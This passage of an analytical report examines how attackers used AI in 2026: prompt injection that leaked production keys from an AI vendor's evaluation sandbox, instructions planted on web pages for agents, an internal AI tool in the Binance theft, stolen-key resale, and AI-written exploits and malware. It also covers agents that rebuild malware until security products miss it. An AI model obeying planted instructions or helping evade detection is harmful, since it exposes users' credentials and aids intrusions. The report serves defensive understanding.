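The unauthorised release was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw on the developer's machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the release was exposed for about eight hours and "no malicious code was delivered". The security company StepSecurity flagged it within 14 minutes.

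StepSecurity estimated that the release was downloaded about 4,000 times. That is close to normal traffic, since Cline's command-line program gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the release installed it without starting it. Cline found no evidence that users' data had been exposed.

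Nobody has explained why an attacker with this much access installed a legitimate program. It could have been a prank, a warning, or preparation for something that Cline interrupted. The attacker could have used the same token to distribute a password stealer like the one in the LiteLLM packages.

### The evaluation system that gave up its keys

The case of GTG-50020, the criminal who took an AI vendor's API keys from its evaluation system, is better evidence that prompt injection can yield valuable credentials. Anthropic says this actor had previously taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million through extortion or by selling the data.

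The evaluation system was a sandbox, meant to keep automated tests separate from everything else, but it held the keys the vendor used to run its production services. If the vendor had kept those keys elsewhere, the planted instructions could not have exposed them, whatever went wrong with the model.

The actor later tried the same method, with small changes for each target, against roughly thirty AI companies. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded, and the only success it describes in detail is the one against the original vendor.

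The actor's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, the actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, and all failed. The stolen keys belonged to customers, and the actor never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its unreleased model stayed safe, but it is well placed to know, since it would have records of anyone using that model. The theft of the keys is also well supported, because Anthropic could probably see the actor's requests switch to the vendor's key. The details of how the vendor's system responded are less certain, since they depend on what the actor's sessions with Claude revealed.

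Anthropic also saw several actors use prompt injection to steal production keys from AI services built on LiteLLM. This was a different method from using the altered LiteLLM packages.

### Instructions left on public web pages

Attackers can also leave instructions on a web page and wait for an agent to read them. In 2026 Google and Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, both searched the public web for such instructions.

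Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of what it found was harmless or merely self-serving, such as jokes, requests that AI systems leave a page alone, and text meant to make an assistant recommend a particular business. Some of the text was meant to steal data or destroy files, but most of that was crude. Unit 42's examples included a page written to persuade an automated ad checker to approve a scam.

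These searches show that people are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory, but not whether it works, because a crawler records the text on a page and not what an agent did after reading it. Investigators would need the agent's logs or evidence of the harm to confirm that an attack succeeded.

Crawls could also miss the more serious attempts. They don't cover private email or support tickets, and a website can show one page to a crawler and another to an AI agent. Crawls can also exaggerate the danger. Security researchers publish many examples of injected text to explain the problem, and a search that looks only for suspicious phrases would count these as attempts.

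### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large exchange. Five days later, Binance published a report that listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) says it could be the largest financial theft ever (the headline's $8 billion is in Singapore dollars). The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

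Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that in June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a fake version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had identified the engineer's role and colleagues.

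In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and arranged a series of fake interviews. Near the end, they had the engineer download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

On October 20, the attackers accessed an internal Binance AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used the tool to compromise the computers of two more people. One was the engineer they had tricked in June, whose new computer held a token for deploying software to Binance's servers. The other was a wallet software engineer. On October 29, the attackers logged on to the wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and started moving money. The first transfers took four minutes. According to AsiaOne, the attackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four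 hours later.

The tool's involvement is reasonably well established. Binance has the records, and it had little reason to invent a detail that makes its security look worse. It also says it has rebuilt the tool and changed its access controls. Binance's first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, suggested only that the attackers might have used an engineer's laptop, but the company was still investigating then.

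What the tool actually did is unclear. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, explains what kind of tool it was or how the attackers got from it to the other computers. At least three explanations fit their accounts:

- The tool included an agent that could act on colleagues' machines, and the attackers tricked it with prompt injection.
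- The attackers used the second engineer's account to make requests that the tool was designed to accept, so nobody had to trick the model at all.
- The attackers exploited an ordinary flaw in the software around the model, or used the tool to send colleagues a malicious file.

Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If the attackers used prompt injection, Binance would need to limit what the model does with text from strangers. If they used an employee's access, Binance would need to limit what that employee could do through the tool. Binance changed the access controls, which fits the second explanation well, but a careful company would probably do that in any of these cases.

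According to Constantin's chronology, the attackers used the tool to reach two developers' systems, then attacked the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials and a script. Some coverage gives the tool a larger role than this sequence supports. Constantin's own opening sentence says the attackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The tool helped them get closer to the money, but there is no published evidence that an AI model moved any of it.

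Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the AI tool was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the rest involved a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal thinks security specialists have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI and have given too little attention to how attackers can use the AI their victims already have.

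Segal is right about the other steps, all of which criminals were using before language models worked well. But this doesn't show that the attackers worked without AI. They could have used it to write the recruiter's messages or the malware, and neither would necessarily leave a trace that Binance could find. Constantin cites warnings from security experts that North Korean groups may be using AI in such thefts.

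Whether the attack was new, as claimed, also depends on the missing details. Intruders have long used companies' internal administration tools to move between computers, because those tools already have the necessary access. If the attackers used Binance's AI tool in the same way, they applied a familiar method to a newer kind of software. If they got a model to do something its owner had forbidden, the case would be much more important, and by far the most expensive known example of prompt injection.

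Segal also called this the first large incident in which the possible misuse of a victim's AI became part of the public record. That is fair if "large" refers to the money, but the Nx attackers had used victims' coding assistants 14 months earlier. Segal advises developers to run a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. That advice holds whichever account of the tool is correct. The second engineer's computer was the attackers' route to the AI tool, and this precaution would have blocked it.

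## Why do attackers steal access to AI models?

Many of the intruders described so far were looking for keys to AI models. Some who attacked VulnCheck's Langflow decoys searched for OpenAI keys, and whoever altered LiteLLM in October 2026 soon checked which models the stolen Amazon accounts could use. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, run models at the owner's expense, and conceal their own identity, because the provider's records link each request to the key owner's account.

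Criminals have used stolen keys in all these ways. Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft sued, sold access to people who wanted to make sexual images. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys to run their own attacks, as GTG-50020 did with the keys from the AI vendor's evaluation system. A lone political hacker, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, mixed their own requests with those of the keys' real owners.

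### From LLMjacking to Storm-2139

Sysdig named the theft of model access "LLMjacking" in May 2024. The word is modeled on "cryptojacking", in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on someone else's machines, and Sysdig has since called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, software for building websites, and tried to use Claude models through the cloud account. Brucato mentions logging in "our setup", so the account was probably Sysdig's own decoy.

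The attackers' script could test credentials for ten AI services without asking any model a real question. It also referred to software that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the keys. Brucato reasonably concluded that the attackers meant to sell access, though a group of friends could use the same software.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) gave more detail on who was using the stolen access. The company had recorded more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them in three hours on one July day. About 95% of the content it analysed was role play, in which a person chats with the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of that was sexual. One user was a student in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, and wanted help with a university project on chatbots.

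Few of these people seem to have been hackers. But Sysdig could only read the prompts of users who had not checked whether the account recorded prompts, so it may have missed the more careful criminals.

Microsoft soon took some of the sellers to court. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of Storm-2139 collected credentials that customers had exposed online, used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's, and resold the access. "Creators" wrote tools to bypass the services' safeguards, "providers" adapted and supplied these tools, often at several price levels, and "users" made the images, many of celebrities.

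In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the network relied on. In 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are allegations in a civil case, but Microsoft could examine its own customers' accounts and was also watching the group's discussions. The evidence for the network's size is much weaker. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with over 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

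### What a stolen key can cost its owner

Brucato calculated the worst-case cost of stolen access to Claude 2, using Amazon's prices and starting limits at the time. Amazon charged $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, an average of $0.016 for equal amounts of each. It allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, so a thief using the full limit would run up $8 a minute in charges, or $11,520 a day in one region and $46,080 a day in four.

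A thief would rarely keep all four regions at their limits for a whole day, so most thefts would have cost much less. But newer models were more expensive, and by September 2024 Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus.

Reported bills have since reached similar amounts. In February 2026, a startup of three developers in Mexico faced $82,314 in charges after a thief used Google's Gemini models on its account for about two days, according to Techzine. The company normally spent about $180 a month with Google. These figures come from a developer's post on Reddit. The developer says the company will go bankrupt if Google insists on payment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*.

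*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published with Mandiant on November 2, offers stronger evidence because it draws on investigations at victims' companies. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. For some, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to David (2026) in *LLMjacking*. These are the worst cases among organisations that called in investigators, so the typical loss is probably far smaller.

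An owner can limit the damage with a spending cap, such as the budget on a LiteLLM virtual key, but the owner's applications also stop working once the thief has used up the budget. Brucato notes that a thief can also shut the owner out by exhausting a provider's usage limits.

### The resale market in 2026

By 2026 some criminal groups specialized in stealing AI access. Anthropic reports that they sell brokers API keys and session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The brokers often supply resellers, who switch to another key or token when one runs out. Most of the stolen access comes from legitimate customers who accidentally left keys in public code, phone apps, websites or chatbots.

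Other groups look for AI servers they can use without stealing a key. Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day, in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine reports that three linked actors found exposed servers, checked that the access worked and made money from it.

Resellers can charge very little because the victims pay for the computing. David describes one service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. At that price, the service would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to collect in a month what some victims have lost in a day.

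Attackers also open accounts in bulk. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described software that automates sign-ups, which attackers can use to collect free trial credits and replace banned accounts. Other software pools accounts behind a single access point, so a group can share the cost or sell access to others. Google saw one group linked to China try to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts. Another, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of this software is freely available and also has legitimate uses, so its popularity is a poor measure of criminal use.

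Buyers in this market can be cheated too. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its subscribers' requests to a different model. The software that subscribers installed to use the service also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

In a similar scheme, criminals distributed malicious copies of popular AI programs, including Claude Code. The malware stayed on the victim's computer and looked for new logins, so victims who reset their stolen logins before removing the malware would have given the thieves the new ones too.

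Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people away from unofficial sellers, but independent researchers have also found signs that some supply the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without the official regional restrictions. In a detailed comparison, three of these services often behaved differently from the official versions, and tests to identify the underlying model suggested that some were not supplying the one they advertised. Four of the 17 providers examined had shut down by the time the paper was written.

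Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand for shadow APIs to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. Many buyers may therefore have no interest in crime and not know whether a seller's access is stolen. The seller's system handles each prompt and answer, so buyers risk exposing everything they type.

### A month on stolen keys

GTG-50029 is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into systems for a political cause) who worked alone. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as companies that supplied their software. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist had built a program that found keys developers had left in public software packages and tested which ones worked.

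Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14. At least four websites were open to attack through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have reinfected the site. On a media outlet's website, a planted script collected technical details from thousands of readers' browsers while the hacktivist looked for the editorial staff's logins.

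The stolen databases totaled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes and included records of party members and donors. The hacktivist also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from children. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

The hacktivist then combined the new material with tens of millions of records from earlier breaches, including national health identifiers, and published a search service on the dark web. The service, which let visitors look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name, was probably the greatest danger to the people in these records.

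Anthropic's estimate of how much data was taken covers a wide range, so its evidence for the amount is probably weaker than its evidence for the hacktivist's methods. Outsiders could in principle check part of the account, because the hacktivist also posted encrypted archives of the stolen data on a leak site.

The hacktivist could probably have started the same campaign on a paid account, since the models provided the help with finding flaws and writing software. With stolen keys, the hacktivist didn't have to pay or give payment details. The keys also made the campaign harder to stop, because the hacktivist's software rotated between them and could have continued with the others if one stopped working.

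### Whose account appears in the records

A stolen key makes an attacker harder to identify from the provider's telemetry. When people misuse their own accounts, the provider has a payment method, contact details and a history of earlier use, even if some of the details are false. When the key is stolen, these records belong to the victim. An investigator who relied on the account name might suspect an innocent company, and suspending the account would also stop that company's applications.

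When access is resold, requests from a student, a role-player and an intruder may all arrive through one key, so even an accurate record of the account's activity would not describe any one person. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that pooling can hide individual patterns of use from providers' safety monitoring.

Investigators then have to rely on other clues. Sysdig placed the Russian student at a particular university from names in the prompts. In the Storm-2139 case, people in an online discussion worked out one member's real first name from what that person had left on code-sharing sites. Anthropic attributed GTG-50029's month of activity to one actor despite the changing keys, and published internet addresses the actor had used. Google says providers can also analyse network data to recognise pooling services. But an internet address may lead only to a reseller, who may not know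 who the customer was or may not want to reveal it.

The victim's own records may also be incomplete. Amazon's ordinary activity log recorded model use but not the prompts or answers, which customers had to choose to save separately. Attackers in Sysdig's first report checked whether an account was saving them, and by September 2024 Sysdig had seen other attackers turn that setting off. Without the prompts and answers, a victim might know exactly what the theft cost but be unable to tell whether the attacker was chatting with a fictional character or planning a break-in.

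When a reseller substitutes another model, attackers may be wrong about which model they used. Someone who bought access from GTG-50021 could sincerely claim to have used Claude in an attack, but Anthropic would have no record of those requests because another model had answered them.

The owner of a stolen key can often help separate the thief's requests from legitimate ones, because the owner knows which programs should have been using the key and when. The provider can then check where the remaining requests came from and, if it kept them, what the thief asked for. This works only if the owner notices the theft. A large company with a high AI bill may overlook extra use that a three-person startup would notice immediately, so large companies' keys are especially useful to a thief who wants to stay hidden.

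## Have attackers used AI to find flaws and write malware?

Attackers have used AI to write exploits and malware, and some of the evidence is strong. It is much harder to show that a model found a flaw for an attacker, or that AI is why attackers now exploit some flaws sooner after disclosure.

### The two-factor bypass

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an intruder who had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the second login check, such as a code from a phone.

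The exploit worked, and well-known criminals had teamed up to use it against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and says this "may have prevented" the attack. Google's summary refers to a threat actor "using" the exploit, but the next sentence describes only a plan. Google mentions no victim, and nobody has reported an attack.

Google does not think the criminals used its Gemini models, so it probably had no record of their exchanges with a model. It inferred the use of AI from the script, which contained many explanatory comments like those in teaching material, an invented severity score, and a neat textbook layout with detailed help menus. Based on signs like these, Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit.

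The invented severity score is the strongest sign of AI use. Nobody had published the flaw, so it had no official score, and a criminal has little reason to grade a private exploit. A model trained on thousands of security advisories might well add a score because advisories usually include one. But a person can also calculate one from the public CVSS formula, perhaps to impress a buyer. The comments and layout could also come from a careful programmer or a borrowed template.

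Alternatively, a person may have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The script would look the same, because all these signs concern how it was written.

Google's evidence that a model found the flaw is the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it should not have. Such a mistake causes no crash, so automated tools that look for crashes or known dangerous patterns tend to miss it. A model that reads the code can notice that the exception contradicts the login rule, but so can a human reviewer, and people were finding flaws of this kind long before language models existed. A model very likely wrote the script, but the published evidence doesn't show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

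### Exploits in a provider's records

The WordPress flaw used by GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used stolen keys, is a better-supported case because the provider saw its model help write the exploit, and the attacker used it on real victims. Anthropic says the hacktivist used Claude to write and debug the exploit, and to build a test set-up for it, in a single session. The previously undocumented flaw was in the timing of WordPress's re-installation process and let an outsider create an administrator account. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed it.

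GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, Hunan province, ran a much larger research effort. Two of them were undergraduates in computing. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government agency behind it.

The group had Claude agents examine the software inside security products and network appliances. The agents guessed where flaws might be, wrote code to test each guess, ran it on copies in the operators' own lab and revised it until it worked. The agents could continue this research while the operators were away.

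According to Anthropic, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major product that organisations use to detect intruders. It also produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. One workflow yielded "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month, some of which may not have been real flaws.

The claim that the exploits worked in the lab is credible because Anthropic probably saw the test results, which the agents needed to revise their code. Outsiders can't check the claim, because Anthropic doesn't name the products. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the products' makers have fixed the flaws, which matters because the group could have kept its exploits for later.

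GTG-10007 also tried to break into appliances of the same kinds that belonged to several governments. Anthropic describes these attempts as a separate workflow and doesn't say which flaws the group tried, so it isn't clear whether they included its new zero-days. The group may have tried old flaws, since its reconnaissance agents checked possible targets for known vulnerabilities.

The group copied students' personal data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's production systems, and took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic doesn't connect any of these break-ins to a zero-day. It says the group gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels, which don't require vulnerability research.

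Other groups have used models mainly to study flaws already public. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws (CVEs) and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Google thinks this gave APT45 a larger stock of exploits than it could have managed without AI, but does not link any of them to a victim. Some attackers also experimented with a Claude skill based on more than 85,000 flaws reported to WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting site, between 2010 and 2016. The skill was meant to help the model spot mistakes in program logic that it might otherwise overlook.

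### Exploits made from patches

An "n-day" is a flaw that is already public and patched. Attackers can often locate one by comparing the software before and after the patch. Writing an exploit for an n-day should be easier for a model than finding a zero-day, because the software's maker has already located the mistake. The attacker then has to reach victims before they install the patch.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server that attackers had left exposed to the internet. It contained exploit_agent, a framework connected to several AI models. The framework compared versions of popular web applications to find the flaw that a patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Google treats the case as real exploitation, and the server also held data stolen from victims.

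The stolen data is good evidence that the server's users had attacked someone, but weaker evidence that exploit_agent's exploits had worked, because the same server held conventional scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. A note in a configuration file described the model keys as being for a "pilot", so the operator may have been adding AI to an operation that already worked.

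Like VulnCheck, Google has seen a great many AI-written exploits that fail. Markovic quotes Google's complaint about "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Defenders have to spend time testing these, and a beginner who relies on one may achieve nothing.

### Malware written with AI

Russia-linked attackers have used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in intrusions aimed at Ukrainian organisations. Both hide their harmful code among large amounts of code that does nothing useful, which makes them look more ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes a language model wrote this filler.

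The evidence is stronger for CANFAIL, whose source code contains comments explaining that certain blocks are not used. A programmer who added inactive code to disguise malware would be unlikely to label it, but a model asked to generate a lot of inactive code might include such comments. Google concludes that the attacker probably made such a request and left the comments in.

LONGSTREAM is a downloader, a program that fetches other malware. It contains coherent but inactive code for unrelated administrative jobs, and in 32 separate places it checks whether the computer is on daylight saving time. A language model could have written this filler, but malware authors have long generated filler with simple programs, which could also repeat a harmless check 32 times. In both cases, there is better evidence that the malware was used against Ukrainian targets than that AI made it more effective,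 since Google gives no figures on whether the filler helped it avoid detection.

Some AI tools leave clearer evidence of their use. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found COINBAIT, a set of web pages that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to collect customers' passwords. The code referred to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions, and the pages loaded images from Lovable's servers. The code also had wordy log messages for each stage of the theft, such as saving a password attempt to the database. Google took these messages as another sign of AI, though the references to Lovable are much harder to explain any other way.

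A Russian espionage actor that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 used AI to write and maintain its malware. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then placed the new version on servers, ready for use. Anthropic links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked group, and identified more than 20 organisations among the actor's targets.

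Security companies recognise much malware by its resemblance to known files, so each new detection used to force the attacker to rework the malware. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can write them. Its records are good evidence that GTG-20006 had automated this reworking. Anthropic gives no figures for how long each new version took to build or how often it got past the security software on a victim's computer.

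Asking a provider's model for help can also expose an attacker. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group also known as MuddyWater, asked Gemini for help with one of the group's own scripts. The script contained the group's control server address and encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the campaign.

### Malware that consults a model while it runs

Most malware written with AI does not need a model once it is finished, but a few programs, such as PromptLock, contact one while running. Four others that do this differ widely in purpose and stage of development.

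| Program | Who found it | What the model had to do | Experimental or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google, June 2025 | Rewrite the malware's own code so that antivirus products would not recognise it | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Reported by CERT-UA and Google, 2025 | Write commands to describe the computer and copy documents | Used against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Google, September 2025 | Write code that downloads and runs another program | Probably a proof of concept |
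| PROMPTSPY | ESET, with further analysis by Google | Interpret a phone's screen and choose where to tap or swipe | Unclear, with no victim described |

Only PROMPTSTEAL's use in real attacks is well established. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, reported the same program under the name LAMEHUG. Google called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, but did not say how many computers were infected or which documents were lost.

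PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the user typed in requests for pictures, the malware used the model Qwen2.5-Coder, through the hosting service Hugging Face, to write Windows commands. It ran these without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Any competent programmer could have written the commands in advance, but the attackers probably left them to the model so that antivirus products would have less to recognise in the file, at the risk that a badly written command would fail.

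PROMPTFLUX was at an earlier stage. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. But in the samples Google examined, the author had left some features unfinished, disabled the function that updated the malware and limited how often it could contact Gemini. Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim. The file names suggested that the author wanted to make money and planned to trick a broad range of people into installing it.

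Google Threat Intelligence Group nevertheless opened its November 2025 report by saying that adversaries were using new AI-enabled malware "in active operations". Of the five programs in its table, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock were experimental, while FRUITSHELL, QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSTEAL had been seen in operations. FRUITSHELL contained text meant to mislead AI-based security products. QUIETVAULT, whose description matches the Nx malware, used AI assistants already installed on victims' machines. Of these three, only PROMPTSTEAL came with its own access to a model.

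The HONESTCUE malware requested the source code for its next stage from Gemini, then compiled and ran it in memory, so the code left no file on disk for antivirus software to inspect. Google Threat Intelligence Group found many slightly different samples, all uploaded to VirusTotal by one submitter who may have been testing whether antivirus products detected them. The developer also used the chat service Discord to test delivery. Google inferred that one person or a small group with modest skills was still trying out the idea, and it found no link to any known group.

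PROMPTSPY is Android malware first identified by ESET. Early public reporting focused on its use of Gemini to work out how to pin the malicious app in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. A model is probably useful for this because the buttons are in different places on different phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group then found that the malware was built for more general use. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, then carries out the taps or swipes that Gemini sends back. The goal is not fixed, so the operators could set others. Google explains what PROMPTSPY could do, based on an analysis of its code, but does not describe anything it did on a victim's phone.

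### How defenders can cut it off

Malware that depends on a provider's model stops getting answers when the provider cancels its access. PROMPTFLUX had its Gemini key written into the code, so Google could disable the AI function in every copy that shared the key by cancelling it. Security companies rarely have such an easy way to affect machines they don't protect. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY.

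A provider can also search its records for the malware's fixed prompts, and the addresses that sent them may lead to infected machines. An organisation can watch its own network for programs that contact an AI service without a good reason, although this gets harder as ordinary AI software becomes more common.

Attackers have already prepared for some of these measures. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key through their control server, without reinstalling the malware. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, so cancelling them would also have interrupted their owners' legitimate work. HONESTCUE's prompts would look harmless to a provider that saw them on their own, since many ordinary programs download a file and run it. PROMPTFLUX requests the latest stable version of its chosen Gemini model, so that it can keep working after Google retires an older one.

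An attacker can avoid the provider by running a downloadable model on their own server. Defenders would then have to find and block that server, as they do with ordinary control servers. Cutting off the model also leaves the rest of the malware in place. PROMPTSPY can record a phone's PIN or unlock pattern and place an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button, and neither function seems to need Gemini.

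### Has AI shortened the time to exploitation?

If models help attackers turn patches into exploits, attackers should be able to exploit a flaw sooner after it becomes public. Several companies have reported shorter times, but they measure different things, and none of their measures show whether the attacker used AI.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with severity scores of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. These figures don't establish the headline's claim that AI helped attackers exploit flaws faster. They measure the time until CISA listed a flaw rather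 than until the first attack, so they would also fall if researchers reported attacks sooner or CISA checked the reports faster.

Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a digest of Mandiant's annual review by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. A negative average means that attacks typically began before a patch or public disclosure, though a few long-running zero-days can lower it considerably. For example, the average would also be minus seven if one flaw were exploited 60 days before its patch and two others 19 and 20 days after theirs.

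Reading patches faster cannot make the number negative, because attackers have no patch to read when they exploit a flaw before one is released. AI could have contributed only by helping them find zero-days. Some attackers may have used it that way in 2025 without anyone noticing, but Google first reported an AI-developed zero-day exploit in May 2026.

The median delay in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days to 80, and the breakdown shows where the change came from.

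| When exploitation became known | 2025, full year | Share | First half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 29% | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 | 9% | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 | 26% | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 | 10% | 56 | 11% |
| More than 2 years after | 228 | 26% | 92 | 19% |
| Total | 884 | 100% | 495 | 100% |

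The share of exploited flaws that attackers used within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell largely because flaws more than two years old made up less of the total, which has little to do with how fast anyone can write an exploit.

One row does fit the idea that attackers are getting faster. In six months of 2026, VulnCheck added nearly as many flaws exploited between one and 31 days after publication as it did in all of 2025. A model that can analyse patches would help attackers most in that window. However, published CVEs also grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, which gave attackers more new flaws to choose from.

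Google's figures show a similar pattern. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026. Over the same periods, the total number of exploited flaws Google counted rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. If that total includes the zero-days, they account for about three of the seven extra flaws a month, and already public flaws account for the other four.

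Much of the rise in zero-days came in the last month of Google's data. Google recorded 22 in August, compared with an average of nine or ten a month over the previous seven months. This may be why VulnCheck, whose data stops in June, saw no increase in flaws exploited on or before the day they were published.

Greig quotes Google's researchers as finding that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But when they explain the increase in attacks on public flaws, they say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to analyse patches with AI. The evidence that AI has contributed to the increase in discoveries is much stronger, because many finders say openly that they used it, while an attacker's exploit usually comes with no such statement.

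The study's main example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. An AI research agent called Hacktron AI found it. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined within a week. Some stole data and others installed cryptocurrency mining software. Neither Greig nor Markovic reports any sign that the attackers used AI to exploit the flaw. The short delay between disclosure and exploitation doesn't show that they did, because attackers can work quickly from a detailed advisory, as they did in the 20-hour Langflow case.

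VulnCheck is the most sceptical of these companies. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) takes the low exploitation rate of flaws found with AI as a strong sign that AI-assisted discovery has not led to a wave of AI-driven attacks. The full report calls the effect so far "real but modest".

But that rate covers only flaws whose finders reported them and acknowledged using AI. Criminals who find flaws with a model won't report them that way, and the rate also excludes attackers who use a model to exploit flaws that others found. To learn whether AI makes attackers faster, researchers would need to compare the delay when an attacker is known to have used a model with the delay in similar cases without one. A server like the one that held exploit_agent could provide some of those times, but the published accounts of it don't include any.

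## How much of an intrusion has AI carried out without a person?

AI agents have carried out most of the technical steps in several real intrusions. In the best-documented cases, though, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Security companies call many of these attacks "autonomous", but they use the word for very different degrees of human involvement.

### Degrees of autonomy

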